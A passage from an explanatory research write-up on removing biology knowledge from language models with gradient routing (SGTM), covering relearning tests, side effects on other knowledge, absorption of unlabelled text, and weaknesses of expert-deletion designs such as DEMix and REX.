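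SGTM could have looked more resistant because it had made the model worse in general. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with the filtered models from earlier in training, when their general performance matched the SGTM model's. The SGTM model still needed about as many steps to recover fully as the model trained without biology articles. But its error on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easy to recover. A test that recorded only the time to full recovery would not have shown this.

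Unlike the fact-based design, this test has the model predict held-out biology articles, which requires vocabulary and style as well as facts, so an improvement doesn't show which facts returned. The comparison with filtered models helps, because they also had to learn the style, but some of the early improvement after SGTM could come from learning vocabulary.

The SGTM model may also have had little biology to recover. Even before the researchers deleted its removable part, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation, evidently because confining biology to so few weights had made it hard to learn. A looser version, which let biology text change more of the model, matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computation before deletion and 12% afterwards. This version would be a harder and more useful test of whether a model can learn a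 subject well and then lose it, but the relearning results are for the stricter one.

The stricter version also weakened the model's other knowledge. Its final performance on general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental topics, it matched a model trained with 38% less computation, compared with 7% less for filtering out biology alone and 67% less for filtering out the related fields too.

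### Text that escapes labelling

Unlike filtering, gradient routing can handle unwanted text that nobody has labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the removable part of the model has learned from labelled text, it also helps predict similar unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so the other weights have less to learn.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text still reaches the weights that are kept. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text therefore had less than 1% of its usual effect on the remaining weights. This share fell as models got larger, which is encouraging, but the largest model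 in this comparison is tiny by current standards.

Separate experts don't necessarily have this advantage. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which has one expert per layer for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, and runs only one of the two on each story. When every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest expert made the model worse at predicting forest stories. When some labels were missing, deleting it made the model better at predicting them, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled forest stories and from many more stories overall.

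REX might have a similar weakness. It keeps general text from using its removable experts, so hazardous text mislabelled as general would presumably train the experts that remain after deletion. Letting unlabelled text use both kinds of expert might reduce this problem, as it does in SGTM. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models without experts and measured prediction error rather than dangerous abilities, so it is unclear whether the approach would work as well in a large mixture-of-experts model. They also expect that a model could still use information about a removed subject if a user supplied it in the prompt.
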